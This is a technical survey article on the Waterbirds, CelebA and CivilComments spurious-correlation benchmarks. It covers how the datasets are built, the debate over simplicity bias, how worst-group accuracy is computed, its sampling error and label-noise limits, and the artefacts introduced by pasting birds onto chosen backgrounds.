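# Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments: how three spurious-correlation benchmarks are built and what their results show

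## Spurious correlations, groups, and the dispute over simplicity bias

Researchers use Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments to test whether a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, relies on a feature that is merely correlated with the right answer. In Waterbirds, the classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures, and most of the waterbirds appear in front of water. In CelebA, it has to tell blond hair from dark hair in photographs of celebrities' faces, and very few of the blond people are men. In CivilComments, it has to identify toxic comments among those people posted online, and the correlated feature is the mention of a social identity, such as a religion.

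Pairings like these occur in ordinary data too, and Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) list several in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, most pictures labelled "tench" show a fisherman holding the fish. Networks trained to recognize pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens specific to particular hospitals. Such a network may perform very well on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data but fail on X-rays from other hospitals.

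Statisticians usually call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, but *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that such a correlation may reflect a stable fact of nature and remain useful. Waterbirds do tend to be near water, for example, so a birdwatcher can reasonably take a lake as a hint. Machine-learning researchers often define the term by what changes between training and use. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) divides the input into a part whose relation to the label is the same in the training and test data and a part whose relation shifts. On that definition, whoever builds the test set partly decides which cues are spurious.

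### One image, four groups

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of their original photographs and pasting them onto photographs of landscapes. Such a composite might show a mallard in front of a bamboo forest, with the correct label "waterbird". The bird itself, with its bill, plumage and shape, is the core feature, the property that defines the label. The background is the spurious attribute, or cue, a property that is correlated with the label in the training data but does not define it. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land, so a classifier that relies on the background will label this mallard a landbird.

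The standard way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimization (ERM). A loss function gives each prediction a penalty, small for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one, and training searches for the network weights that minimize the average penalty over all training examples. Every example counts equally, and the penalty doesn't depend on why a prediction was right.

Researchers seldom start such training from scratch. Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a widely used image network with fifty layers, that had already been trained on another task. They then fine-tuned it, which means they continued its training on the birds. The earlier training usually uses ImageNet, and a network trained on those images can already represent beaks and feathers as well as lakes and trees. If a fine-tuned network represents the bird well, pretraining may be part of the reason.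 Kirichenko and colleagues were aware of this, and report similar results on other datasets without pretrained weights.

A group is the set of examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute. Waterbirds has two labels and two backgrounds, so it has four groups. Its training set has 4,795 images: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The last two, in which the bird and background don't match, are the minority groups. A rule that uses only the background gets 4,555 of the 4,795 images right (95%), but gets every minority image wrong.

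So a high average can hide a complete failure on a rare group, and real networks show a milder version of this. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a network with ordinary settings, and it scored 97.3% on the Waterbirds test images when each group was weighted by its share of the training set. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst on, was 60.0%. Yet it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It apparently hadn't learned enough from these exceptions to handle new ones, which suggests that it had memorized many of them.

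CelebA's groups likewise combine hair colour and gender, and the smallest is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. In CivilComments, groups can overlap because one comment can mention several identities.

### Simplicity bias

In principle, a network could learn to recognise the bird and ignore the forest. The usual explanation for why it relies on the forest is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent (which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss) to prefer simple predictive features to complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the task of telling white swans from bears. Colour alone is a simple rule, but it fails on polar bears. Shape would nearly always give the right answer but requires a more complicated rule.

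They also gave "simple" an exact meaning. A feature's simplicity is measured by the fewest straight pieces needed to build a decision boundary that gets the best accuracy the feature allows. A feature that separates the classes with a single cut is as simple as possible, while one in which the classes alternate in five bands needs four pieces. The definition works well for a few columns of numbers, but nobody can count the pieces for "has a duck's bill" in a photograph, so other researchers have turned to proxies. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, measure how much a network's output fluctuates along straight lines between training inputs. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, compare a network's sensitivity to coarse and to fine detail in an image. They found a consistent trend with their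 measure but not with an adapted version of the earlier one. Researchers also disagree about where the bias comes from. Many attribute it to gradient descent, while Teney and colleagues cite work on untrained networks that traces it to the architecture.

Backgrounds are plausibly simple in any of these senses, but this is a hypothesis, and Shah and colleagues present it as one.

Simplicity alone does not settle which feature wins. How often the cue agrees with the label matters too, and a toy model in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows how the two combine. The input there is a pair of numbers. One is the label (+1 or −1) multiplied by a strength c, and stands for the core feature. The other is the spurious attribute (also +1 or −1) multiplied by a strength s. The attribute agrees with the label in a fraction p of cases. The condition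 for simplicity bias is then

s(2p − 1) > c.

The factor 2p − 1 is zero when the attribute agrees with the label half the time and one when it always agrees. If training starts from zero weights, the two sides of the inequality are proportional to the first updates that gradient descent makes to the two features' weights, so the inequality holds when the cue's weight gets the larger first update. At 95% agreement, as in Waterbirds, the factor is 0.9, and the cue has to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature. At 75%, it would have to be twice as strong. In the paper's experiments, which trained a linear model on such data with different strengths and rates of agreement, the model switched from one feature to the other where the inequality predicts.

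The amount of data matters as well, on the account that Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give. They treat learning as compression. An ideal learner picks the model with the smallest total L + N × D, where L is the number of bits it takes to describe the model, N the number of training examples, and D the average number of extra bits per label that the model's imperfect predictions cost. A background rule has a small L and a large D, and a rule about birds the reverse. Setting the two totals equal gives the size of dataset at which the learner should switch from background to bird:

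N = (L for the bird rule − L for the background rule) / (D for the background rule − D for the bird rule).

Below that size, the preference for simplicity does harm. With much more data, however, the learner may start to use complex cues that predict well only in the training environments, and the preference then protects against this. Marty and colleagues found that real networks moved between features in the order the theory predicts. They tested this on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, so the evidence for this account still comes from artificial cues.

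### What the two sides claim

The argument that simplicity bias does serious harm relies largely on experiments of that kind. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a photograph of a car or a truck, so that either half was enough to predict the label, and found that standard image networks used the digit alone and ignored the vehicle. They concluded that simplicity bias can be extreme, and conjectured that it holds more widely and helps explain why classifiers that do well on familiar data fail when the data change.

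Critics reply that a planted cue is cleaner and more predictive than the cues in ordinary data. The digit is easy to read, always sits in the same place and, in that experiment, always agrees with the label. When Kirichenko and colleagues let it disagree in 1% or 5% of the training images, the networks learned the vehicles (and the other core features they tried) well. With a perfect digit, their networks failed just as Shah and colleagues' had, so they do not present this as a refutation. Chang and colleagues object that most studies of simplicity bias use small models or tasks that the experimenter controls. In their own tests on CLIP, a large model that matches images with text, a stronger bias went with better accuracy on data unlike the training data. Teney and colleagues conclude that the bias is close to optimal for ordinary image classification but detrimental where a shortcut is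 available.

The reply has weak points. In one of Shah and colleagues' numerical datasets, small networks relied only on the simplest feature, even though it predicted the label just 95% of the time and the complex features predicted it perfectly. So an imperfect cue can dominate, at least in data designed to allow it. There is also some evidence from real photographs. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2023) reports an 11.4% relative gain on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong, from suppressing easily computed features in a network's lower layers. This fits the claim that simplicity bias is harmful, though it does not prove that the suppressed features were spurious. The broadest form of the reply, that ordinary data contain nothing as clean as a planted cue, cannot be right, because a metal token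 on an X-ray is about as clean as a cue can be.

It is still unclear how common such cues are, and how strong a cue must be before a model relies on it instead of the core feature. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) sorts shortcuts into three grades. A perfect shortcut occurs in only one class and in every example of it. A semi-perfect one occurs in only one class but not in all its examples, and the rest are soft. The stacked digits are perfect shortcuts. The backgrounds in Waterbirds, gender in CelebA and the identity mentions in CivilComments are soft, because each value of the attribute occurs with both labels.

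### Which parts are artificial

Researchers do not agree, even for Waterbirds, on whether the benchmarks belong with planted cues or with ordinary data. *Complexity Matters* (2024) calls Waterbirds "semi-synthetic" and groups it with coloured digits, *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) calls it a "real" dataset, and Barsbey and colleagues class it as "naturalistic", along with CelebA. These descriptions conflict because "synthetic" can refer to the input, the correlation or the labels. The input is artificial if the experimenter made or assembled it, and natural if it is a photograph or text as someone took or wrote it. The correlation is artificial if the experimenter chose how often cue and label go together. The labels are natural to the extent that they record a fact that would hold without the dataset, such as a bird's species, and artificial to the extent that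 they rest on someone's rule or judgement.

| Dataset | Input | Correlation | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Artificial: real birds pasted onto real landscapes | Artificial: set at 95% | A rule that sorts species into waterbirds and landbirds |
| CelebA | Natural: photographs as found | Found in the collection | Marks for attributes such as blond hair |
| CivilComments | Natural: comments as written | Found in the collection | Votes of human raters |

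These classifications are provisional. Data are synthetic when the experimenter made both the cue and the input, semi-synthetic when the experimenter combined real material, and natural when both the data and the correlation are as found. By these definitions, Waterbirds is semi-synthetic, while CelebA and CivilComments are natural. Natural data are not necessarily representative. For example, the correlation between gender and blond hair in CelebA comes from photographs of celebrities.

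Because Sagawa and colleagues constructed the Waterbirds images, they could put half of each kind of bird on each background in the validation and test sets, which let them measure the rare groups on more images. They could not create more photographs of blond men for CelebA. But nobody knows in advance whether a network treats a mallard pasted onto a background as it would treat one photographed there. With any kind of input, a wrong label can make a correct prediction look like reliance on the spurious cue.

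What the benchmarks contribute to the dispute depends on how well the cue alone predicts the label. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, argue that besides how often the cue and label occur together, it also matters how easily the model can learn the cue and how hard the intended task is. For example, a network trained on greyscale images cannot use colour, however well colour predicts the label.

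Low worst-group accuracy can occur whether or not the model has learned the core feature. A network that calls the mallard a landbird may be unable to recognize a mallard, or it may represent the bird well but give the forest more weight. The difference matters for Shah and colleagues' claim that networks ignore complex features. It also matters for the remedy, since reweighting features the network already has may be enough. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that networks repaired in this way remain susceptible to spurious correlations.

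If simplicity bias does the same harm wherever a cue is available, a finding on pasted birds should hold for photographs of faces and for written comments, and a training method that helps on one should help on the others. Bell and colleagues compared published results across benchmarks of this type and found that the best methods often differ from one benchmark to another.

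## Worst-group accuracy: how it is computed and how precise it is

Researchers compare training methods on these benchmarks mostly by worst-group accuracy, and the best methods often differ by less than the error in that measurement.

To compute it, researchers take each group g in the test set and divide the number of examples the classifier gets right by the number of examples in the group. Call the result a(g). Then

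worst-group accuracy = the minimum of a(g) over all groups g.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among four groups in Waterbirds and CelebA. In CivilComments it is usually the lowest among sixteen groups, a toxic and a non-toxic group for each of eight identities.

Papers normally report an average as well. For Waterbirds, a plain average over the balanced test images would give the minority groups far more weight than they have in training. Sagawa and colleagues therefore report the adjusted average accuracy, which weights each group by its share of the training set:

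adjusted average accuracy = the sum over all g of (N(g) / N) × a(g),

where N(g) is the number of training images in group g and N is their total, 4,795.

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports four group accuracies for an ERM model on Waterbirds: 99.3% for landbirds on land, 96.3% for waterbirds on water, 73.3% for landbirds on water and 72.6% for waterbirds on land. The worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these, 72.6%. The average is 97.3% when the groups are weighted by their training shares and 85.4% when they are weighted equally. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses "adjusted accuracy" for accuracy on a group-balanced dataset, which corresponds to equal weighting.

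The 56 waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the training images, so raising accuracy on that group from 60% to 100% would raise the adjusted average by 0.4 × 1.2%, or about half a percentage point. A drop in accuracy of two thirds of a point on landbirds on land would cancel the gain.

### Choosing the model

Researchers have to choose some training settings themselves, including the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the strength of the ℓ2 penalty, which penalizes large weights to discourage the network from fitting every training example exactly. They try several values and keep the model that scores best on a validation set, which is data used for neither training nor testing. In their comparison of methods, Sagawa and colleagues kept the model from the pass with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

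Computing worst-group accuracy on the validation set requires a group label for every validation image. Someone has to guess the spurious cue in advance and label each image for it, which is supervision even if the training procedure never receives a group label.

Liu and colleagues measured how much depends on it. Their own method, JTT, trains a network for a short time, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second network on data in which those examples appear many times over. They compared it with two other methods that need no group labels in training. CVaR DRO minimizes the loss on whichever fraction of the examples currently has the highest loss. LfF trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one and gives more weight to the examples on which the biased network fails. Each method had its settings chosen twice, by average and by worst-group accuracy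 on the validation set. The test results for the worst group were:

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Every result from tuning for average accuracy is below what Liu and colleagues got from plain ERM by tuning it for the worst group (72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA). Much of the gain from methods "without group labels" therefore came from the group labels on the validation set. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports a similar collapse on CelebA, where many methods that infer the groups did worse than ERM without the validation group labels.

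A small number of labels may be enough, though. When Liu and colleagues cut the Waterbirds validation set to a tenth of its size, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 86.9%, as good as with the full set. With a twentieth, it fell to 76.0%. On CelebA, JTT scored 82.2% with a twentieth of the validation set, slightly more than with the full set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023) uses the labelled validation images to train a second network that estimates each training image's group. With 5% of the labels, the method's accuracy fell by 1.8 points on Waterbirds and 0.6 on CelebA.

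These results are hard to interpret because the reduced sets are so small. A twentieth of the Waterbirds validation set is about 60 images, and only about seven of them would be waterbirds on land, so a choice between models that rests on those seven is partly luck. Even the full validation set has more waterbirds on land than a practitioner could expect. Sagawa and colleagues balanced its backgrounds, and they warn that tuning on a skewed set would probably be noisier. The set has 133 waterbirds on land among its 1,199 images, but would have about 14 if it had the same proportions as the training set.

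When no group labels are available, the simplest substitute for worst-group accuracy is worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any class (blond or dark hair, for example). Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and compared ways of choosing among them. On CelebA, stopping training at the highest worst-class accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 5.0 points below that of an oracle that picks the best worst-group score directly. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave a result 18.6 points below the oracle's. On CivilComments the gaps were 3.2 and 13.7 points. Worst-class accuracy probably works on CelebA because blond people are the rare class, so settings that help the network recognize blond hair in general also help with blond men. That would not carry over to a dataset where the classes are balanced and the accuracy gaps are entirely between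 groups in the same class.

Other substitutes use estimated groups. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) splits the validation set into "environments" with different shares of minority-group examples, and picks the model with the best accuracy in its worst environment. *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2024) automatically detects attributes in the validation images, computes the accuracy on the images that contain each attribute, and averages the results.

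### Sampling error

If a classifier has true accuracy p on some kind of image, its measured accuracy on a random sample of n such images varies with a standard error of

sqrt(p(1 − p) / n).

About 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of p. For the worst-group score, n is the size of one group, not the whole test set.

The groups are small, which limits the precision of their accuracies. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) lists 831 waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, 642 of them in the test set. At an accuracy of 87%, the standard error on those 642 is sqrt(0.87 × 0.13 / 642), or 1.3 points, and the 95% margin is ±2.6 points. For the 133 in the validation set, the margin is ±5.7 points. CelebA has 1,749 blond men, of whom 1,387 are in the training set, leaving 362 for validation and test. About 180 of these are in the test set, a number that also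 fits the standard errors that Sagawa and colleagues report. At 88% accuracy, the margin for this group is ±4.7 points, and a different prediction on one photograph changes the accuracy by more than half a point.

*Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu et al., 2025) collects published results that can be compared with these margins. On Waterbirds, five methods score between 91.4% and 93.0%, a difference of about ten test images. On CelebA, six methods score between 87.0% and 89.8%, a difference of five photographs. The ranking within either set means very little, but the gap on CelebA between ERM, at 46.9%, and any of the six methods is clearly real.

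Comparisons between two methods can be somewhat more precise than these margins suggest. Both methods are tested on the same images, and an image that is hard for one is often hard for the other, so the difference between their scores is usually less noisy than it would be with separate samples. The right comparison counts the images on which the two methods disagree, but a table of group accuracies doesn't include those counts.

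Tables often print a ± value, but it may not measure sampling error. Qiao and colleagues describe theirs as the standard deviation over five training runs with different random seeds. This leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of test images, because every run is tested on the same ones. They report 92.9% ± 0.0 for their own method on Waterbirds, although the sampling error of that figure is about one point. In the same table, the ± values for group DRO, 1.1 on Waterbirds and 2.3 on CelebA, are identical to those that Sagawa and colleagues calculated from test-set size, so the table appears to mix two kinds of error.

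Neither kind accounts for how much the ERM baseline varies between papers. For ERM on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues report 60.0% with ordinary settings, Yang and colleagues 69.1%, Liu and colleagues 72.6% and Qiao and colleagues 74.9%. The most likely reason is differences in tuning and training settings. A method's improvement over ERM can therefore change by about 15 points depending on which paper's ERM result is used.

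The formula is unreliable for very small groups. If a model gets all seven images in a group right, p(1 − p) is zero, so the formula gives an uncertainty of zero. The Wilson interval, a standard correction, would run from about 65% to 100%. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for measuring performance on subgroups, uses this interval for accuracy.

### The minimum of noisy numbers

Measured worst-group accuracy is biased downward as well as noisy, because it is the minimum of several noisy estimates. Suppose a classifier is equally accurate on several groups of the same size. If the sampling errors are independent and roughly normal with standard error s, the expected minimum lies below the true accuracy by 0.56s for two groups, 1.03s for four and 1.77s for sixteen. Two groups of 642 images with a true accuracy of 90% have a standard error of 1.2 points each, so the measured worst-group accuracy will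 average about 89.3%.

The bias disappears when one group is far worse than the rest. In Liu and colleagues' results, ERM correctly classifies 47.2% of blond men and 89.1% of blond women, the next-worst group, and sampling error could not plausibly reverse that order. The bias matters most for methods that bring the groups close together, as good methods should. It can lower their scores by up to about a percentage point relative to those of poor methods.

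*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) analyses the same problem in fairness studies, where researchers measure how much accuracy differs between demographic groups. Part of the measured difference is sampling error, so the usual measures exaggerate the disparity. Bootstrapping (recomputing the measure on many random resamples of the test set) does not fix this, because the resulting interval is built around a biased estimate. Some tools drop groups below a minimum size, which makes the results more stable but leaves out people the audit was meant to protect.

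*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) reports a range for worst-group accuracy instead of a single figure. The optimistic figure is the minimum after adding 1.64 standard errors to each group's accuracy, and the pessimistic figure is the minimum after subtracting them. For Liu and colleagues' ERM model on Waterbirds, the range is 69.7% to 74.8%, and the plain minimum is 72.6%. The pessimistic figure comes from waterbirds on land. The optimistic one comes from landbirds on water, whose accuracy is known more precisely because the test set has 2,255 of them. The two groups' accuracies differ by only 0.7 points, so it is not clear which group is really the worst.

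### Wrong labels and the noise ceiling

Now suppose that a share e of the test labels in a group is wrong, that there are only two possible labels, and that the errors have nothing to do with the model's mistakes. A model with true accuracy a gets credit in two cases. Its prediction is right and so is the label, which happens with probability a(1 − e), or its prediction is wrong and the label is wrong in the same way, which happens with probability (1 − a)e. So

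measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If a binary classifier's true accuracy is a, and a fraction e of the test labels are wrong independently of the classifier's errors, its measured accuracy is a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. With a = 95% and e = 5%, that is 90.5%. A perfect classifier would score 95%, and this limit of 1 − e is called the noise ceiling. The formula can be rewritten as a(1 − 2e) + e, so wrong labels also multiply the differences between models by 1 − 2e. With 20% wrong labels, a true lead of five points is measured as three.

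A low rate of labelling errors overall doesn't guarantee a low rate in the smallest group. On the counts in Mussard and colleagues, CelebA has 84,434 photographs of men, and only 1,749 of these are labelled blond. If annotators had wrongly marked 1% of the non-blond men as blond, nearly half of the 1,749 labels, about 830, would be wrong. The same errors would hardly affect the average.

The assumption of independence can fail in ways that raise or lower the score. A network trained on labels with the same systematic mistakes may learn to reproduce them and get credit for agreeing with wrong test labels, so its score can exceed the ceiling. If instead the labels are wrong mostly on pictures that the model judges correctly, the score is lower than the formula predicts.

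### Why a group fails

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, says that a model that does not exploit spurious attributes should have high worst-group accuracy. Researchers often infer from low worst-group accuracy that a model relies on such attributes, and *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) calls a significant drop from average to worst-group accuracy a strong indicator of this. But a model can also do badly on a group because it saw too few examples of it, or because the group's examples are hard or mislabelled.

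Sagawa and colleagues' results contain two different failures on Waterbirds. In one, the network apparently memorized the exceptions and scored 60.0% on the worst group in the test. In the other, they stopped training after one pass through the data instead of 300, and the network got 7.1% of the worst group right in training and 6.7% in the test, so it had never fitted the exceptions. Both test scores are low, so training accuracy is needed to tell the two failures apart.

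Rare labels can also lower a group's accuracy. ERM classified 89.1% of CelebA's blond women correctly, compared with 95.1% of dark-haired women, even though most blond people in the data are women and the gender cue should therefore help. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is because the label is rare, since only 15% of the training photographs show blond hair. Yang and colleagues formally divide such causes into spurious correlation, imbalance between attribute values, imbalance between classes, and attributes missing from training. They find a substantial spurious correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA but list CivilComments only under the two kinds of imbalance. If so, a low worst-group score on CivilComments may have little to do with a spurious cue.

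Comparing groups within one class removes some of the ambiguity. Waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water contain the same kinds of bird, so differences in how hard the birds are to classify should largely cancel out. The 24-point gap between the two groups in Liu and colleagues' figures therefore comes mostly from the background and from the rarity of the combination in training. This comparison can't separate those two effects, because the background predicts the class only if exceptions are rare. Some images don't have a clear group because their background shows both land and water, as Ghosal and Li point out.

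### Other scores

Several researchers have proposed measures to supplement or replace worst-group accuracy. *Out of Spuriousity* reports minority-group accuracy, in which the group is chosen by its size in the training data, so every method is scored on the same group. It also reports the gap between accuracy on the official test set and accuracy on a test set without the spurious correlation. A small gap means that the model performs similarly on common and rare groups, though a uniformly poor model would also have a small gap.

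Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, object that the average and the minimum each reflect only one extreme of the possible changes in the mix of groups. They propose a measure that covers the range between the two, δ-worst accuracy, which is the lowest weighted average of the group accuracies over all weights within a distance δ of some reference mix. If the reference is equal weights, δ = 0 gives the plain mean of the groups, and a very large δ gives the accuracy of the worst group. For the ERM model with accuracies of 72.6%, 73.3%, 96.3% and 99.3%, a δ of about 0.19 (measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) allows weights of roughly 40% on each of the two low-accuracy groups and 10% on each of the others, which gives a score of about 78%. Because the score draws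 on several groups, it is less sensitive to sampling error in any single one, but it depends on the choice of δ, and a different choice can change the ranking of the methods.

When there are many groups, Mussard and colleagues suggest tuning on the accuracy of the M worst groups instead of the single worst. In their experiments on images with artificially varied styles, this improved the final worst-group accuracy when there were many more than four groups.

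Another objection, from Yang and colleagues, is that worst-group accuracy measures the share of a group's members the model classifies correctly, but not how trustworthy a given prediction is. Precision measures that. For the blond class, it is the share of people the model calls blond who are blond. Across their models, the lowest precision for any class tended to fall as worst-group accuracy rose. A plausible explanation is that a network can classify more blond men correctly by calling more people blond, including some who aren't. These errors hardly matter for hair colour, but Yang and colleagues also ran the comparison on chest X-rays, where the equivalent model finds more of the sick patients in its worst group but also flags more healthy patients as sick.

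## Waterbirds: cut-out birds on chosen backgrounds

Sagawa and colleagues put the Waterbirds images together from two existing collections, one of birds and one of scenes.

### How the images are made

The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. For each photograph, CUB gives the species and a mask marking the pixels that belong to the bird, which a program can use to cut the bird out of its original scene.

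The species alone decides the label, regardless of where the bird was photographed. Sagawa and colleagues count a bird as a waterbird if it is one of eleven kinds of seabird (albatross, auklet, cormorant, frigatebird, fulmar, gull, jaeger, kittiwake, pelican, puffin or tern) or one of six kinds of waterfowl (gadwall, grebe, mallard, merganser, guillemot or Pacific loon). Every other bird is a landbird. The released labels don't follow this rule for three species, which affects some of the results below.

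The backgrounds come from Places, a database of about ten million photographs of scenes. Waterbirds uses only its ocean and natural lake categories for water, and its bamboo forest and broadleaf forest categories for land. The land backgrounds therefore include no beaches, fields or streets. This probably makes the background cue easier to learn than a wider range of land and water scenes would, since dense foliage and open water look very different even at low resolution. A network that does well on the test images may also still have trouble with other settings, such as a duck on a beach.

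Every scene is either forest or open water, so the presence of one background always means the absence of the other. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) flags Waterbirds as low-quality for this reason and reports the Waterbirds results only in an appendix. The paper compares ways of removing a concept from a network's internal representation of an image. It tests whether removing one concept disturbs another, so it needs concepts that can vary separately. The lack of separate variation matters less for worst-group accuracy, which only needs every image to fall into one group.

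The last step pairs birds with backgrounds so that 95% of training birds appear on a background that matches their class. The exceptions in each class are chosen at random, so a bird's pose or size should be related to its background only by chance. In ordinary photographs, pose or size is often related to background, since a duck on grass is usually standing and a duck on a lake is usually swimming.

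Sagawa and colleagues released the script along with the images, so others can choose different backgrounds or group sizes. According to the documentation of *group DRO*, their code repository, rerunning the script will not reproduce the dataset exactly because the random seeds differ. The 56 waterbirds on land in the training set are therefore a single random draw, and everyone who downloads the dataset trains on the same 56. Another draw might give somewhat different results, and repeated training runs on the same images do not measure this variation.

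The groups have these sizes:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

Papers report different numbers of training waterbirds on water. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) gives 1,057, while *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) gives 1,018. The totals support the higher figure. It brings the training set to 4,795 images, and adding the 1,199 validation images gives 5,994, the number of photographs in CUB's official training portion. With 1,018, the sum is 39 short. The lower figure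 doesn't look like a simple misprint, because Yadav and colleagues also list 5,090 images for this group, five times 1,018, after adding four generated versions of each. They may have trained on slightly fewer images than other researchers did.

### Skewed training, balanced testing

Sagawa and colleagues kept CUB's official split into training and test photographs, and set aside a random fifth of the training photographs for validation.

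In the validation and test sets, each class is split evenly between land and water backgrounds, but the classes differ in size. Landbirds make up 78% of the test images, so a classifier that labeled every bird a landbird would get 78% right. A classifier that used only the background would get 50% right, compared with 95% on the training images. Both classifiers would have a worst-group accuracy of zero.

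If the test set had the training proportions, about 64 of its 1,284 waterbirds would be on land instead of 642. For a method with 87% accuracy on that group, the 95% margin would then be about ±8 points instead of ±2.6, and the differences between most published methods would be much too small to detect.

Because the validation set was balanced, the settings Sagawa and colleagues used to compare ERM, reweighting and group DRO did not depend on chance results from a few images. Group DRO trains a network to minimize the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners would more typically hold out a random part of their own training data, and would then probably face the noisier tuning already mentioned.

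Some methods also train on the validation set. Last-layer retraining, introduced by Kirichenko and colleagues, keeps a trained network's features fixed and refits only its final layer on group-balanced data, usually from the validation set. That set has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. To make the comparison fairer, Jo and colleagues refit the layer on training images only, and list a worst-group accuracy of 90.2%. Yadav and colleagues list 92.3% for last-layer retraining with group labels from the validation set. The difference is in the expected direction, but with 642 test images it could easily be sampling error.

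### What pasting changes

A pasted bird differs from a photographed one in several ways. Masks are rarely perfect, so they may include a thin rim of the old background or cut off part of a wing. The bird and the new background were photographed in different light. The procedure Sagawa and colleagues describe has no step for matching the bird's size to the scene, so a hummingbird can be as tall as a tree. A duck photographed while swimming may appear in a bamboo forest without legs, floating above the ground.

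*ExMap* (Chakraborty, 2024) describes Waterbirds as a synthetic dataset made to test a model's reliance on the background. The images don't have to look natural for this purpose, as long as their flaws don't help predict the label. Every image has a pasted edge, so the presence of an edge alone can't help. But a rim of the original background might, because waterbirds are mostly photographed on or near water, and some of that water could still surround a bird pasted onto a forest. A body cut off at the waterline might also help, because it strongly suggests that the bird was swimming.

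Either hint would indicate the right label in all four groups, so a network that used them would score higher on the worst group without having learned much about bills or plumage. Mismatched light and scale could lower the score by making the birds harder to recognize than in ordinary photographs. We can't tell from worst-group accuracy alone which effect is larger, or whether either is large enough to matter.

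There seem to be no direct tests of this, and the nearest evidence concerns which part of the image a network relies on. *Decompose and Compose* (Noohdani, 2024) used heat maps that estimate how much each region of an image contributes to a network's prediction, and averaged the scores separately over the bird and the background. On the Waterbirds training images, the network generally attended to the bird, especially on images with a low loss. On images that stack a handwritten digit on a photograph, where the digit is the spurious cue, the network generally attended to the digit.

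This suggests that a network attends less to a pasted background than to a planted digit. It is weak evidence about artefacts, however, because maps of this kind in a ResNet-50 usually have seven by seven cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels of the input, which is too coarse to separate a bird from its outline. A network that relied on a rim of water left over from the original photo would also appear to attend to the bird. Most of the training images also have the usual background for their class, so the averages mainly describe cases where the bird and background match.

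Researchers who generate extra training images have run into the same flaws. Noohdani's method makes new minority examples by recombining parts of existing images, but *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation* (2025) argues that the poor quality of these compositions limits the method's performance. It proposes keeping the background and changing the bird with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Yadav and colleagues instead keep the bird and use a diffusion model to generate a new background around it. They then paste the original bird back with a slightly shrunken and blurred mask, which should remove most of any rim left from the old background.

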